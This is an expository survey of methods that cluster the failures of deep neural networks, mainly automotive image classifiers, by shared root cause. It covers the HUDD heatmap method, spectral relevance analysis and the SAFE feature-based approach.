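# Clustering failures of deep-learning systems by shared root cause

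## Failures, triggering conditions and defects

Clustering by root cause is a way to find out why a trained neural network fails. A program collects the inputs that the network gets wrong and groups similar ones together, without labels for their causes. An engineer then looks for the reason the network fails on each group. The aim is to reduce thousands of failures to a few dozen problems that engineers can describe and fix. The methods come mostly from software engineering, and much of the work deals with networks that process camera images in cars.

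IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems, is developing one such network, which classifies images of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, trained it on 61,063 images from an eye simulator and tested it on 132,630. It classified 95.95% of the test images correctly and failed on the other 5,371. Safety standards for road vehicles require an account of the situations in which a component may be unsafe, so an engineer has to explain why the network fails on these images. Some show closed eyes or barely visible pupils, and in others the gaze falls close to the line between two directions. The number of distinct problems behind these failures depends on what counts as a "root cause", and the literature uses that term for at least two different things.

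### Three terms

A failure is an output that is wrong or unsafe by a stated criterion, and an input on which the system fails is a failure-inducing input. For a classifier, the criterion is usually that the predicted class differs from the label. A network that outputs a number also needs a tolerance. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) leave the choice of tolerance to a domain expert. The 2020 study set it at an average error of four pixels for a network that locates 27 points on a face. With a tolerance of three pixels, the same network might well have had more failures.

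The term "triggering condition" comes from road safety. The standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification is wrong or a component performs too poorly. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) sets out the causal chain behind the standard. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition in the driving scene activates it. The component then produces an erroneous output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Suppose an object detector with too low a detection rate misses a stopped car in heavy rain. The low detection rate is the insufficiency, and the rain is part of the triggering condition. The car's colour is also visible to the camera, but it may have had nothing to do with the miss.

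In the standard, a triggering condition helps cause the failure. The industry body ASAM describes triggering conditions similarly in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, saying they "serve as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction". A clustering method can only find that some property of inputs, such as darkness, is associated with failure. In clustering, a triggering condition is therefore only a property associated with failure, until someone shows that it helps cause the failure.

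A defect is a flaw in the model, its training data or its specification whose correction stops a set of failures. If a model fails on dark images, a shortage of such images in the training set might be a defect, but the darkness itself is not, because developers can't correct it. Many papers call a defect a "fault". *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025), for example, uses "failure" for the observed misbehaviour and "fault" for the underlying defect in the model. Under this definition, to say that two images fail because of the same defect is to predict that one correction would fix both.

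### Why nobody can point to the faulty line

The prediction is easier to test in ordinary software. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) gives an IEEE standard's definition of a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. When a faulty statement runs, it can put the program into an incorrect state, and if that state leads to a wrong output, the user sees a failure. Programmers write these statements and can change them, then run the failing inputs again. Kotheimer, Le Goues and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University used this to develop a method for sorting crashes that changes the program and assigns crashing inputs to bugs according to the effect. They needed it because the usual quicker methods, which compare superficial traces of crashes, can leave hundreds of supposedly unique crashes that all come from one bug.

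Faults are hard to count in ordinary programs. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) quotes the complaint that software engineering has no specific definition of a fault. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016) define a part of a program as a fault if some replacement for it makes the program "strictly more-correct", meaning that the new program handles every input the old one handled and at least one more.

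Their example is a loop that should add up the array elements $a[1]$ to $a[N]$ but adds $a[0]$ to $a[N-1]$. It gives the right answer only when $a[0]$ equals $a[N]$. A programmer can repair it either by making the loop run from 1 to $N$ or by making it add $a[i+1]$ instead of $a[i]$. By the definition, both the loop bounds and the addition are faults. Yet either repair makes the program correct, so the other part is no longer a fault, and making both changes breaks the program again. Even a program of a few lines can therefore have two faults but need only one repair.

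Defects are harder to identify in a trained network. The code that runs it multiplies and adds, usually without error. The network's behaviour is determined largely by its weights, and no specification gives the correct value for any single weight. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists the architecture, training settings, training data and software framework as other influences on behaviour. Training also involves chance, so a second run with identical settings can produce a slightly different model.

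They then measured how many different repairs could fix a faulty model. The benchmark had 22 models with known faults, 13 artificial and nine from real bug reports, each with one known repair. A search program changed one setting at a time (the learning rate, the loss function, the number of neurons in a layer), trained each variant ten times and looked for variants whose average performance matched or beat the known repair's. Within 48 hours per model, it found an average of 69 alternative repairs for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones. It found none for four models.

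If a defect is what you correct to stop the failures, a model with 69 equally good corrections has no obvious single defect. Humbatova and colleagues compared the corrections by average performance on the test set. Two corrections with equal accuracy may fix different images, so a finer comparison might distinguish some of them. But a model can also have several defects at once. The real models in the study had 2.7 known faults each on average, and one had five, including the wrong optimiser and the wrong loss function.

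The strict definition that Diallo and colleagues use for programs also doesn't carry over well to networks. Retraining can shift many weights at once. If it corrects 300 images but spoils five that the old network got right, the new network isn't strictly more correct, so the retraining doesn't count as a repair. For networks, we have to accept a correction that stops a set of failures without doing much harm elsewhere, and judge how much harm is acceptable.

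### What "root cause" means in practice

In their 2020 study, Fahmy and colleagues use the definition from an ISO vocabulary of software engineering, in which a root cause is the source of a defect, and removing it reduces or eliminates the defect. (ISO uses "defect" for the problem that the source produces; in the terms above, the source is the defect.) Much like the definition for programs, this one defines a cause by repair. However, the study's next sentence describes root cause analysis for networks as characterising the inputs that lead to erroneous results, which is a search for triggering conditions.

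In their example, a network labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set has a severe gender imbalance. This imbalance is the defect, and adding images of female doctors would correct it. An engineer notices that the failing images show doctors with long hair. Long hair is the triggering condition, the visible sign that leads her to the imbalance. She still has to infer the defect from that sign, and a different inference, such as that the training images of nurses all show long hair, would suggest a somewhat different correction.

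Later papers in the same line make the shift more explicit. Fahmy and colleagues (2022) call hazard-triggering events the root causes of network failures. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) say that they seek root causes "in terms of characteristics of the input images". Their hypothetical example is a network that judges whether a car seat is occupied, with a cluster of failing images in which a child seat holds a bag. An engineer would learn from that cluster that bags in child seats cause the network to err. She might then retrain it with more objects in child seats or, if that doesn't work, add a radar sensor.

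A safety engineer often needs to know only which conditions trigger a failure. If a network fails when a driver's head is turned and a shadow falls across the face, she can estimate how often drivers will meet that situation without knowing which weights cause the failure. Adding a radar sensor is also a good countermeasure, even though it leaves the network unchanged. The problem arises only when someone infers that images with a shared property also share a defect, because the number of situations in which a network fails can be much larger or smaller than the number of defects in it.

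### Hard cases

A single gap in the training data may cause failures in images that have little in common. Fahmy and colleagues also tested a network that sorts images of heads into nine poses. All its training images came from six computer-generated faces, and the test images came from a different one. Accuracy was 94.45% in training and 44.07% on the new face, with 1,580 failures among 2,825 images. They attribute the drop partly to the unfamiliar face. If they are right, a reclining head and a head turned to the bottom left may fail for the same reason, too few faces in the training data, even though the images look nothing alike. An engineer who grouped the failures by pose would get tidy groups but could miss this shared cause.

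Conversely, two problems can act together on one image. In an example from the 2022 paper, a network misjudges gaze when the driver's head turns by more than 60 degrees and the light comes in at an angle above 45 degrees, so that both eyes are barely visible and in shadow. The network may cope with turned heads and with shadows separately and fail only on the combination, in which case better training on either might fix the failure, just as either repair fixed the summing program. Or each condition may be enough to cause a failure, in which case an engineer who deals with the shadows will see no improvement on this image until she also deals with the turned heads. Most clustering algorithms put each image in at most one group, so this image has no natural place under either explanation.

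Some of the gaze network's failures involve borderline gazes. Its labels come from cutting a continuous angle into ranges, and an eye is looking "top center" if the angle lies between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees. An image at 68 degrees is labelled "top center", while an almost identical image at 67 degrees gets a neighbouring class. Fahmy and colleagues attribute these failures to an incomplete training set with too few borderline cases. More borderline images may well help, but any classifier with limited precision will make some mistakes right at a cut-off, however much data it has, and it isn't clear that those mistakes come from a defect. The face-point network is allowed an error of up to four pixels, while the gaze network is allowed none. If engineers allowed it two degrees, many of these failures would probably disappear without any change to the network. One could call the missing tolerance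 a defect in the specification, or say that these images were never failures in any sense that matters to a driver.

The clearest of the hard cases is one that retraining alone cannot fix, because the network's eight gaze directions leave out the middle. When an eye looks straight ahead, the network has to choose one of the eight, and Fahmy and colleagues found that it chose "top center" for some of these images and "top left" for others. Both errors have the same cause, a class missing from the specification. Adding a "middle center" output and relabelling the data should correct the whole set, so by the test of repair this is one defect, although the new class would have borderline cases of its own. Closed eyes are a similar problem, since they have no visible gaze to classify.

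Some failures originate outside the network and its specification. The simulator also produced eyes in unlikely face positions, which Fahmy and colleagues attribute to their limited control over it. The remedy is to improve the simulator. De Vita and colleagues cite a definition of a fault in a deep-learning component as an inadequacy that stems from a human mistake in development or training. The missing class fits that definition well, the shortage of faces fits it if a tight budget counts as a mistake, and the borderline gazes hardly fit it.

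### Distance, clusters and noise

To group failures automatically, a program first needs a measure of how alike two of them are. It represents each failing input as a feature vector, a list of numbers. The numbers can come from a heatmap, which scores how much each pixel or neuron contributed to the network's output; for one layer of a network like the gaze classifier that gives 169 × 256, or 43,264, numbers per image. They can also come from a feature extractor, a second network, often trained on other data, whose internal activations serve as a description of the image. The usual measure of difference is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to many dimensions:

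$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in the two lists and $m$ is the length of each list.

The scale of each feature can change how a clustering algorithm groups the same failures. Suppose two images differ by 30 degrees in head angle and by 0.9 in eye openness, which is measured from 0 to 1. The distance between them is 30.01, and eye openness has almost no influence on it. Dividing the head angle by its full range of, say, 60 degrees reduces the distance to 1.03, and eye openness then contributes more than head angle. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 for this sort of reason.

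Hierarchical clustering, in its common bottom-up form, starts with each input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges pairs of clusters until one remains. A popular rule, Ward linkage, chooses the merger that least increases the spread within clusters. The mergers form a tree, which the user cuts at some height, and a lower cut gives more and smaller clusters. In k-means, the user fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It works best when clusters are roughly round. Both algorithms put every input into some cluster, and both will return the number of clusters the user requests even if the data don't naturally form that many groups.

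DBSCAN groups inputs that lie in dense regions. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An input with at least that many neighbours within the radius becomes part of a cluster's core, and the cluster spreads from one core input to the next within that radius. Clusters can therefore have any shape, and the algorithm labels any input outside them "noise". HDBSCAN, a later variant, tries a range of densities and keeps the clusters that persist over much of that range, so it can find tight and loose clusters in the same data. The user sets a minimum cluster size rather than a radius.

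Noise here means only that an input has too few close neighbours. A network's failure on such an input can still have a real cause, perhaps a dangerous one, that appears only once in the test set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues removed the noise points before further analysis because an input outside every cluster has no associated fault under their definition. This removed 58 of 1,215 failing test images for one network that reads handwritten digits, and 213 of 3,009 for one that reads house numbers.

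Density is hard to judge when each input has hundreds or thousands of features, because the inputs are thinly scattered. Many methods therefore compress the feature vectors first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first few directions preserves most of the variation; a common rule is to keep enough for 90%. UMAP can follow curved structure, which PCA cannot do because it only takes weighted sums of the original features. UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbours, then looks for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that preserves those links as well as possible. One of its settings controls how tightly it may pack points together, so how tight the clusters look in a UMAP plot depends partly on the user's choice.

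The silhouette score rates the result. For each input, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of a clustering is the average over all inputs. With $a = 2$ and $b = 8$ an input scores 0.75. A value near 1 means compact clusters far apart, a value near 0 means that clusters touch, and a negative value suggests that inputs have landed in the wrong cluster. The score favours rounded clusters, which puts it somewhat at odds with DBSCAN. De Vita and colleagues tried standard quality measures for choosing the number of clusters, and found none that gave reliable choices across all their datasets.

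A more basic limit is that the silhouette score depends only on distances, not on causes. If the head-pose failures fell into nine compact groups, one per pose, the score would be excellent even if all nine groups came from the same shortage of faces.

### From clusters to defects

Inferring defects from such clusters relies on the claim that inputs that fail for the same cause have similar representations. Fahmy and colleagues' intuition is that images that fail for the same cause should have similar heatmaps, since a heatmap records which neurons mattered for an output. This is plausible when the cause is a hidden pupil, but less so when it is the shortage of faces, which may affect different neurons in different poses. De Vita and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim from a network that predicts steering angles. They planted artificial defects and clustered inputs by their features,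 including inputs that did not fail. The inputs that exposed a planted defect were concentrated in one to five clusters, and often in just one. The claim therefore seems to hold for some defects but not for others.

The argument also depends on the converse, that inputs which lie close together fail for the same cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues assume that similar failing inputs in a cluster fail for similar reasons. This can be wrong when the inputs resemble each other in ways unrelated to the failure. Fahmy and colleagues (2022) warn of a search that produces only blue-eyed people with their heads turned by 45 degrees, when eye colour has no effect on the network's output. Two images may also lie close together because they share a background, while one fails because of a shadow and the other because of a half-closed eye.

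The algorithm must also cut where the causes differ. Even if both claims about closeness were true, the number of clusters would still depend on the height of the cut, k, or the minimum cluster size. A low cut can split the borderline gazes into one group per boundary, and a high one can merge them with the missing middle class. The algorithm cuts where distances grow or density drops, and whether causes change at the same places is an empirical question. Another assumption, usually unstated, is that each failure has one cause. Without it, the shadowed and turned face belongs in two clusters.

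These premises imply that distinct clusters are distinct defects. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call this an approximation, though a practical and plausible one, and *CAFD* (2026) relies on their approach to estimate how many faults a set of tests detects. But if "cause" means a property of the inputs, as it does in practice in most of these papers, the premises imply only that distinct clusters have distinct triggering conditions. To conclude that the defects are also distinct, one must assume that each triggering condition corresponds to its own defect, and the nine head poses may be a counterexample.

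## Grouping failures by heatmaps

Fahmy and colleagues' method, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), computes heatmaps for the images that a deep neural network (DNN) gets wrong and clusters images with similar heatmaps. Whether these clusters can match root causes depends partly on what the heatmap values measure.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

HUDD's heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output score among the neurons that produced it. The calculation starts at the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give this rule for passing relevance down to the next layer:

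$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ in the lower layer to neuron $j$, usually the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Each neuron distributes its relevance to the layer below in proportion to these contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the network's output.

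Suppose a tiny gaze network has three inputs, for the pupil, the eyelid and the skin, and two neurons between them and the output. Neuron A receives 2 from the pupil and 2 from the eyelid, for a total of 4. Neuron B receives 3 from the eyelid and −1 from the skin, for a total of 2. The network adds A and B to get a score of 6 for "top left". Working backwards from that score, we assign a relevance of 4 to A and 2 to B. A's relevance splits evenly, with 2 going to the pupil and 2 to the eyelid. B passes $\frac{3}{2} \times 2 = 3$ to the eyelid and $\frac{-1}{2} \times 2 = -1$ to the skin. The heatmap is then 2 for the pupil, 5 for the eyelid and −1 for the skin, which add up to the score of 6.

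HUDD uses a variant that, in fully connected layers, counts only connections with positive weights. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) presents this variant as a special case of a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the example, the skin lowered B through a negative weight, so the variant ignores it and gives all of B's relevance to the eyelid. The heatmap becomes 2, 4 and 0, which still adds up to 6 but no longer shows that the skin counted against the answer.

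HUDD computes a failure's heatmap from the score of the class that the network wrongly selected, so the heatmap shows what raised that score. If a shadow causes a failure by lowering the score of the right class, the heatmap may give the shadow little or no relevance. A method that propagates the difference between classes might do better here, but Fahmy and colleagues decided against such methods because they thought the heatmaps would leave out too many neurons and harm the clustering.

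Missing features are also hard to see in a heatmap. Because a contribution is a product of activation and weight, a neuron with zero activation gets no relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that, in a common type of network, the basic rule gives each input a relevance of roughly its value times the slope of the output, with zero as an implicit reference point. When an eye is closed, the neurons that normally respond to a pupil are presumably inactive. The heatmap can show that the network relied on the eyelid instead, but it doesn't mark the missing pupil. Closed eyes might still form a cluster, because their heatmaps all lack relevance for the pupil.

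### Wrong reasons for right answers

Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps before HUDD, mainly to find out whether a classifier was right for the wrong reasons. They call such behaviour the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, shrinks the heatmaps of many images of one class to the same size and applies spectral clustering. This builds a graph linking similar heatmaps and analyses it through the eigenvalues of a matrix. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated clusters, which a person then inspects.

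They tried it on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, with an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses well. The heatmaps of the horse pictures formed four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

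The tag appears in two clusters because one contains upright pictures and the other wide ones. Resizing the heatmaps to the same shape probably puts the text in a different place in each cluster. Removing the tags from the training pictures would presumably correct both, so the two clusters count as one defect if defects are defined by the repair they need.

The method also found a problem that the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network trained on the same kind of photographs recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that its developers had added to make the images square. This padding was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane images. When the researchers changed it, the network's output changed strongly. In both cases the clusters only suggested a cause, and the evidence for it came from editing the images.

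*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by scoring how separable each class's clusters are, so that an engineer knows which classes to inspect first. A high score means the classifier uses clearly different strategies within a class. Some of these strategies may be valid, such as the one that relies on the horse itself rather than the tag.

### How HUDD forms its clusters

HUDD applies the same idea to failures alone, and to the network's internal layers as well as its input. For every failing image, it computes a heatmap of each internal layer. Fahmy and colleagues prefer internal layers because these tend to ignore details such as the background. The face-point network has no class score, so HUDD starts from the point with the largest error. It also clusters that network's failures in seven runs, one for each part of the face.

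The numbers in different layers have different ranges, so HUDD rescales them. For layer $L$, it finds the smallest and largest value in any of the heatmaps and converts each entry $H$ to

$$\tilde{H} = \frac{H - \min_L}{\max_L - \min_L}$$

HUDD rescales every entry in a layer in the same way, so all distances within the layer change by the same factor and each image keeps the same neighbours. The rescaling matters only later, when HUDD compares layers.

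Next, HUDD computes the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images. The gaze network's 5,371 failures make about 14.4 million pairs for each layer. HUDD then uses hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage to build one tree of mergers per layer. Fahmy and colleagues chose hierarchical clustering over k-means because a single tree contains a grouping for every possible number of clusters, whereas k-means must be rerun for each number. The whole step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network.

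HUDD still has to decide where to cut each tree. For this it uses a measure called the weighted intra-cluster distance, or WICD. Let $\mathrm{ICD}(C_j)$ be the average distance between two images in cluster $C_j$, let $|C_j|$ be the number of images in it, and let $|C|$ be the number of images in all $k$ clusters together. Then

$$\mathrm{WICD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{ICD}(C_j)\,\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}$$

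For example, six failures could have single-entry heatmaps with the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. Ward linkage gives the groups below. With three clusters, the average distances are 0.133 in the group of three and 0.1 in the pair. The third cluster has only one image, so its average distance counts as zero. Weighting these averages by cluster size gives $0.133 \times \frac{3}{6} + 0.1 \times \frac{2}{6} = 0.1$, and dividing by three gives 0.033.

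| Clusters | Groups | Size-weighted distance | WICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | {0, 0.1, 0.2}, {0.6, 0.7, 1} | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | {0, 0.1, 0.2}, {0.6, 0.7}, {1} | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 4 | {0, 0.1}, {0.2}, {0.6, 0.7}, {1} | 0.067 | 0.017 |

In the toy example, WICD falls steeply at first and then flattens, and a fourth cluster only splits a group that was already tight. Someone judging by eye might choose two or three clusters. HUDD chooses the number by estimating the slope of the WICD curve and applying the knee-point method, which finds where the curve bends most sharply. Fahmy and colleagues added the weighting by size because the plain average distance fell too smoothly to show where further splitting stops being useful.

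Because the measure is divided by $k$, a knee in its curve does not show that the failures fall into natural groups. Even if splitting made the groups no tighter, two clusters would halve the measure and three would cut it to a third, which also produces a curve with a bend.

Finally, HUDD compares the layers and keeps the clusters from the one with the lowest WICD, on the grounds that they are the most cohesive. Layer size and outliers can also skew this comparison. Euclidean distance adds up differences over all entries, so larger layers tend to have larger distances. If two heatmaps differ by 0.1 in every entry, they are 20.8 apart in a layer with 43,264 entries but only 6.4 apart in one with 4,096. A single extreme value can also raise a layer's maximum and so shrink all its distances. The layer with the lowest WICD may therefore be the smallest one, or one with an outlier, rather than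 the one where causes are easiest to tell apart.

### What the clusters contain

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks. Four process simulated images of eyes or heads. The other two process photographs, one to tell whether a person wears glasses and one to recognise traffic signs.

| Task of the network | Failures | Clusters | Share of failures to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% |
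| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.82% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% |
| Points on a face | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 8.35% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% |

The last column assumes that an engineer looks at five images per cluster. For the gaze network, that is 80 of 5,371 images, or 1.5%. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), a paper about the software, gives a median of 6.87% for the six networks. These percentages follow from the number of clusters and the assumption of five images, so they don't show that five images are enough to recognise a cause. The software can also play all the images in a cluster as an animation, at about 100 a minute. At that speed an engineer could watch every gaze failure in 54 minutes, which suggests that sorting the images helps more than reducing their number.

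The face-point network has so many clusters because the seven separate runs produced about ten each. The other five networks have between 14 and 20 clusters each, although their tasks have little in common and their numbers of failures vary more than tenfold. Each of these networks may really fail for 14 to 20 reasons, or the division by $k$ could be pushing the counts towards a similar range, since it is partly responsible for the bend in the WICD curve whatever the images show.

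Fahmy and colleagues describe five of the 16 gaze clusters, which they label C1 to C5:

- C1 contains eyes in unlikely face positions, with the pupil barely visible.
- C2 contains closed eyes.
- C3 and C4 contain gazes close to the line between two directions.
- C5 contains eyes that look straight ahead, for which the network has no class.

Clustering by heatmap grouped the failures better than sorting them by the network's wrong answer would have, as C5 shows. The missing class led to two different wrong labels, "top center" and "top left", so sorting by wrong answer would have separated these images. It would also have put some of them with images from C3 that the network labelled "top center" for a different reason, a gaze near the boundary with "top right". HUDD's clusters avoid both mistakes, which is good evidence that heatmaps contain more information about causes than the outputs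 do.

The clusters correspond less closely to defects. C1 and C2 both show eyes with a hidden pupil, but one requires a change to the simulator and the other a change to the classes. C3 and C4 share a defect if one batch of borderline training images would correct both, but they may not if each boundary needs its own images.

The descriptions also come from people who looked at the clusters with the gaze angle printed on each image, which makes a borderline gaze easy to recognise. An engineer with photographs from a real car usually wouldn't have that angle. The 2022 paper does show clusters from a head-pose network that processes real photographs. One cluster contains faces turned left with the eyes looking right, and the paper attributes these failures to an incomplete training set.

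Simulator settings vary less within most clusters than among all the failures, so the images in a cluster usually have something in common. But Fahmy and colleagues allow for "spurious" clusters of diverse images with no clear common cause. Some are to be expected, since hierarchical clustering assigns every image to a cluster.

### Causes that affect the whole image

Heatmaps may work less well for failures caused by blur, noise or darkness. Attaoui and colleagues, including the developers of HUDD, compared 99 combinations of image features, compression and clustering algorithms. They took images that a network had classified correctly, blurred, darkened or otherwise altered them until it failed, and checked whether images with the same alteration were clustered together. Clusters based on heatmaps were generally more mixed than those based on features from networks trained on other data.

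They suggest this happens because a heatmap mainly shows which pixels influenced the output, while blur affects all pixels. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, the network may respond to different regions in each. Their heatmaps would then differ, and the two images would land in different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

The way HUDD measures distance makes this plausible. In a convolutional layer, the heatmap has a separate entry for each learned feature at each position in the image, such as 256 features at 169 positions. Suppose one heatmap is all zeros except for a 1 for some feature at one position, and another is all zeros except for a 1 for the same feature at the next position. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2}$, the same as if the two 1s were for different features. Two failures that rely on the same feature in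 slightly different places therefore count as no more similar than two that rely on different features. Failures with a small, local cause can also scatter for this reason, and the source tag on the horse pictures seems to be an example.

On the other hand, a cause that affects the whole image might change the size of the relevance values. These add up to the output score, so if blur makes the network less confident, they will all tend to be small. The heatmaps (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, even though they have no feature in common, so weakly classified images could end up in the same cluster. But such a cluster would mix blurred images with dark ones and any others that had a low score.

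Attaoui and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their explanation. For the gaze network and for one that locates other cars on the road, the planted causes were noise, blur, darkness and a change of scale, all of which affect the whole image. When HUDD's heatmaps were compressed with UMAP and clustered with DBSCAN, each cause accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. K-means on the uncompressed heatmaps produced no such cluster for any of the causes. The heatmaps must therefore have contained information about these causes, but whether the clusters reflected it depended on the compression and clustering methods. UMAP and DBSCAN found only two of the same four causes in the network for open and closed eyes, so the combination doesn't work reliably.

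This success also leaves unanswered part of Attaoui and colleagues' objection that images with the same cause scatter. A cause counts as found if it dominates at least one cluster, so blur could count even if the blurred images were spread over ten clusters or DBSCAN discarded many of them as noise. Such a result would help an engineer who wants to know whether blur is a problem, but not one who wants to know how many problems there are.

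### Similar relevance and the same defect

Even a perfect heatmap leaves out the correct answer. For a classifier, HUDD computes relevance from the class the network chose and never uses the correct label. If two almost identical eyes lie on either side of a boundary and the network classifies both as "top center", one answer is wrong, but the heatmaps will be nearly the same. Fahmy and colleagues met this problem when they used the clusters to select new images for retraining. An image that the network handles correctly can lie close to a cluster of failures, so they limited how many new images each cluster could take. Selecting images with the clusters gave somewhat better accuracy than selecting them at random.

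Two failures with similar heatmaps can also need different corrections. For example, the gaze network might rely on the eyelid both when an eye is closed and when it is half-closed. The closed eye would need a new class, while the half-closed eye may already have a suitable label but too few similar training images. A heatmap shows how the network's existing weights led to an answer, but the defect may lie in the data or the classes that produced those weights.

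The propagation rule can itself make heatmaps similar. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical comparison of such methods, warns that some rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. HUDD's restriction to positive weights allows this. Suppose a patch of background raises two active neurons by the same amount, and one neuron increases the final score while the other reduces it equally. The patch then has no effect on the score, but the positive-weights rule still assigns it relevance because it counts only the neuron that increases the score. The basic rule would assign it zero. If many images contain that patch, HUDD may group them by it even though it played no part in the failures.

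The choice of rule is also partly a matter of convention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that using different rules for different layers tends to give more faithful heatmaps than using a single rule. It adds that custom rules can break "implementation invariance", the property that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical heatmaps. Without that property, two such networks could have the same failures but get different clusters. An engineer could check for this by repeating the clustering with several rules and trusting only the groups that appear every time.

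Some recent work makes such checks easier. The HUDD software requires a network with relevance propagation built in, and includes two designs adapted this way. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead propagates relevance through the record of operations that common software libraries already keep for training. This should spare engineers much of the work of adapting each new network, though it doesn't change what relevance means.

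Another refinement could help with causes that appear in different places in different images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes conditional relevance propagation, which restricts the calculation to chosen channels of a layer to produce a separate heatmap for each learned concept. If one channel responded to text, an engineer could add up its relevance over the whole picture and compare the totals. The upright and wide horse pictures would then have similar totals, wherever the tag was. But the sum would also discard the position of a shadow on a face, which may be what separates one cause from another for a gaze network.

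## Grouping failures by learned features and written descriptions

Some methods describe each failure by activations, which are the outputs of a network's neurons, or by a few sentences of text, and then cluster the descriptions. A heatmap combines what the failing network computed for an image with how much each part of that computation contributed to the wrong answer. These descriptions leave out the contributions, and some don't use the failing network at all.

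The activations can come from the failing network itself. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) describes SelfChecker, a tool that compares an input's activations with those of the training data to predict misclassifications. Such activations depend on the network's weights, so they can reflect its peculiarities, but they also fail to separate inputs that the network confuses. If the gaze network can't distinguish a closed eye from one looking down, both kinds of image have nearly the same activations and will end up in one cluster, even though only the closed eye needs a new class.

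A feature extractor trained on other images may well separate the two, but its activations don't depend on the failing network. If an engineer replaced the gaze network with a different one, every image would keep the same features.

A written description can include information that is missing from both kinds of activation, such as the correct answer or the order of events before a crash. A language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, usually writes the description. This model normally has no access to the failing system's weights or training data, so its explanation of the cause is a guess.

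### SAFE

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAFE, a replacement for HUDD. HUDD only works on networks with relevance propagation built in, and companies often buy networks they can't modify. Attaoui and colleagues also suspected that HUDD's distances were imprecise, because only a few neurons matter for any one failure and the distance adds up thousands of tiny differences among the rest.

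SAFE needs only the failing images. It shrinks each one to 224 × 224 pixels and feeds it to VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SAFE keeps the activations of a late layer, 512 numbers per image, rather than VGG-16's classification. (The later tool paper by Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), *SAFE*, gives 4,096, which suggests a different layer.) PCA then reduces the 512 numbers to 256. Attaoui and colleagues chose 256 by trying every power of two from 2 to 256 and comparing silhouette scores. Because 256 was the largest value they tried, keeping more might have been better.

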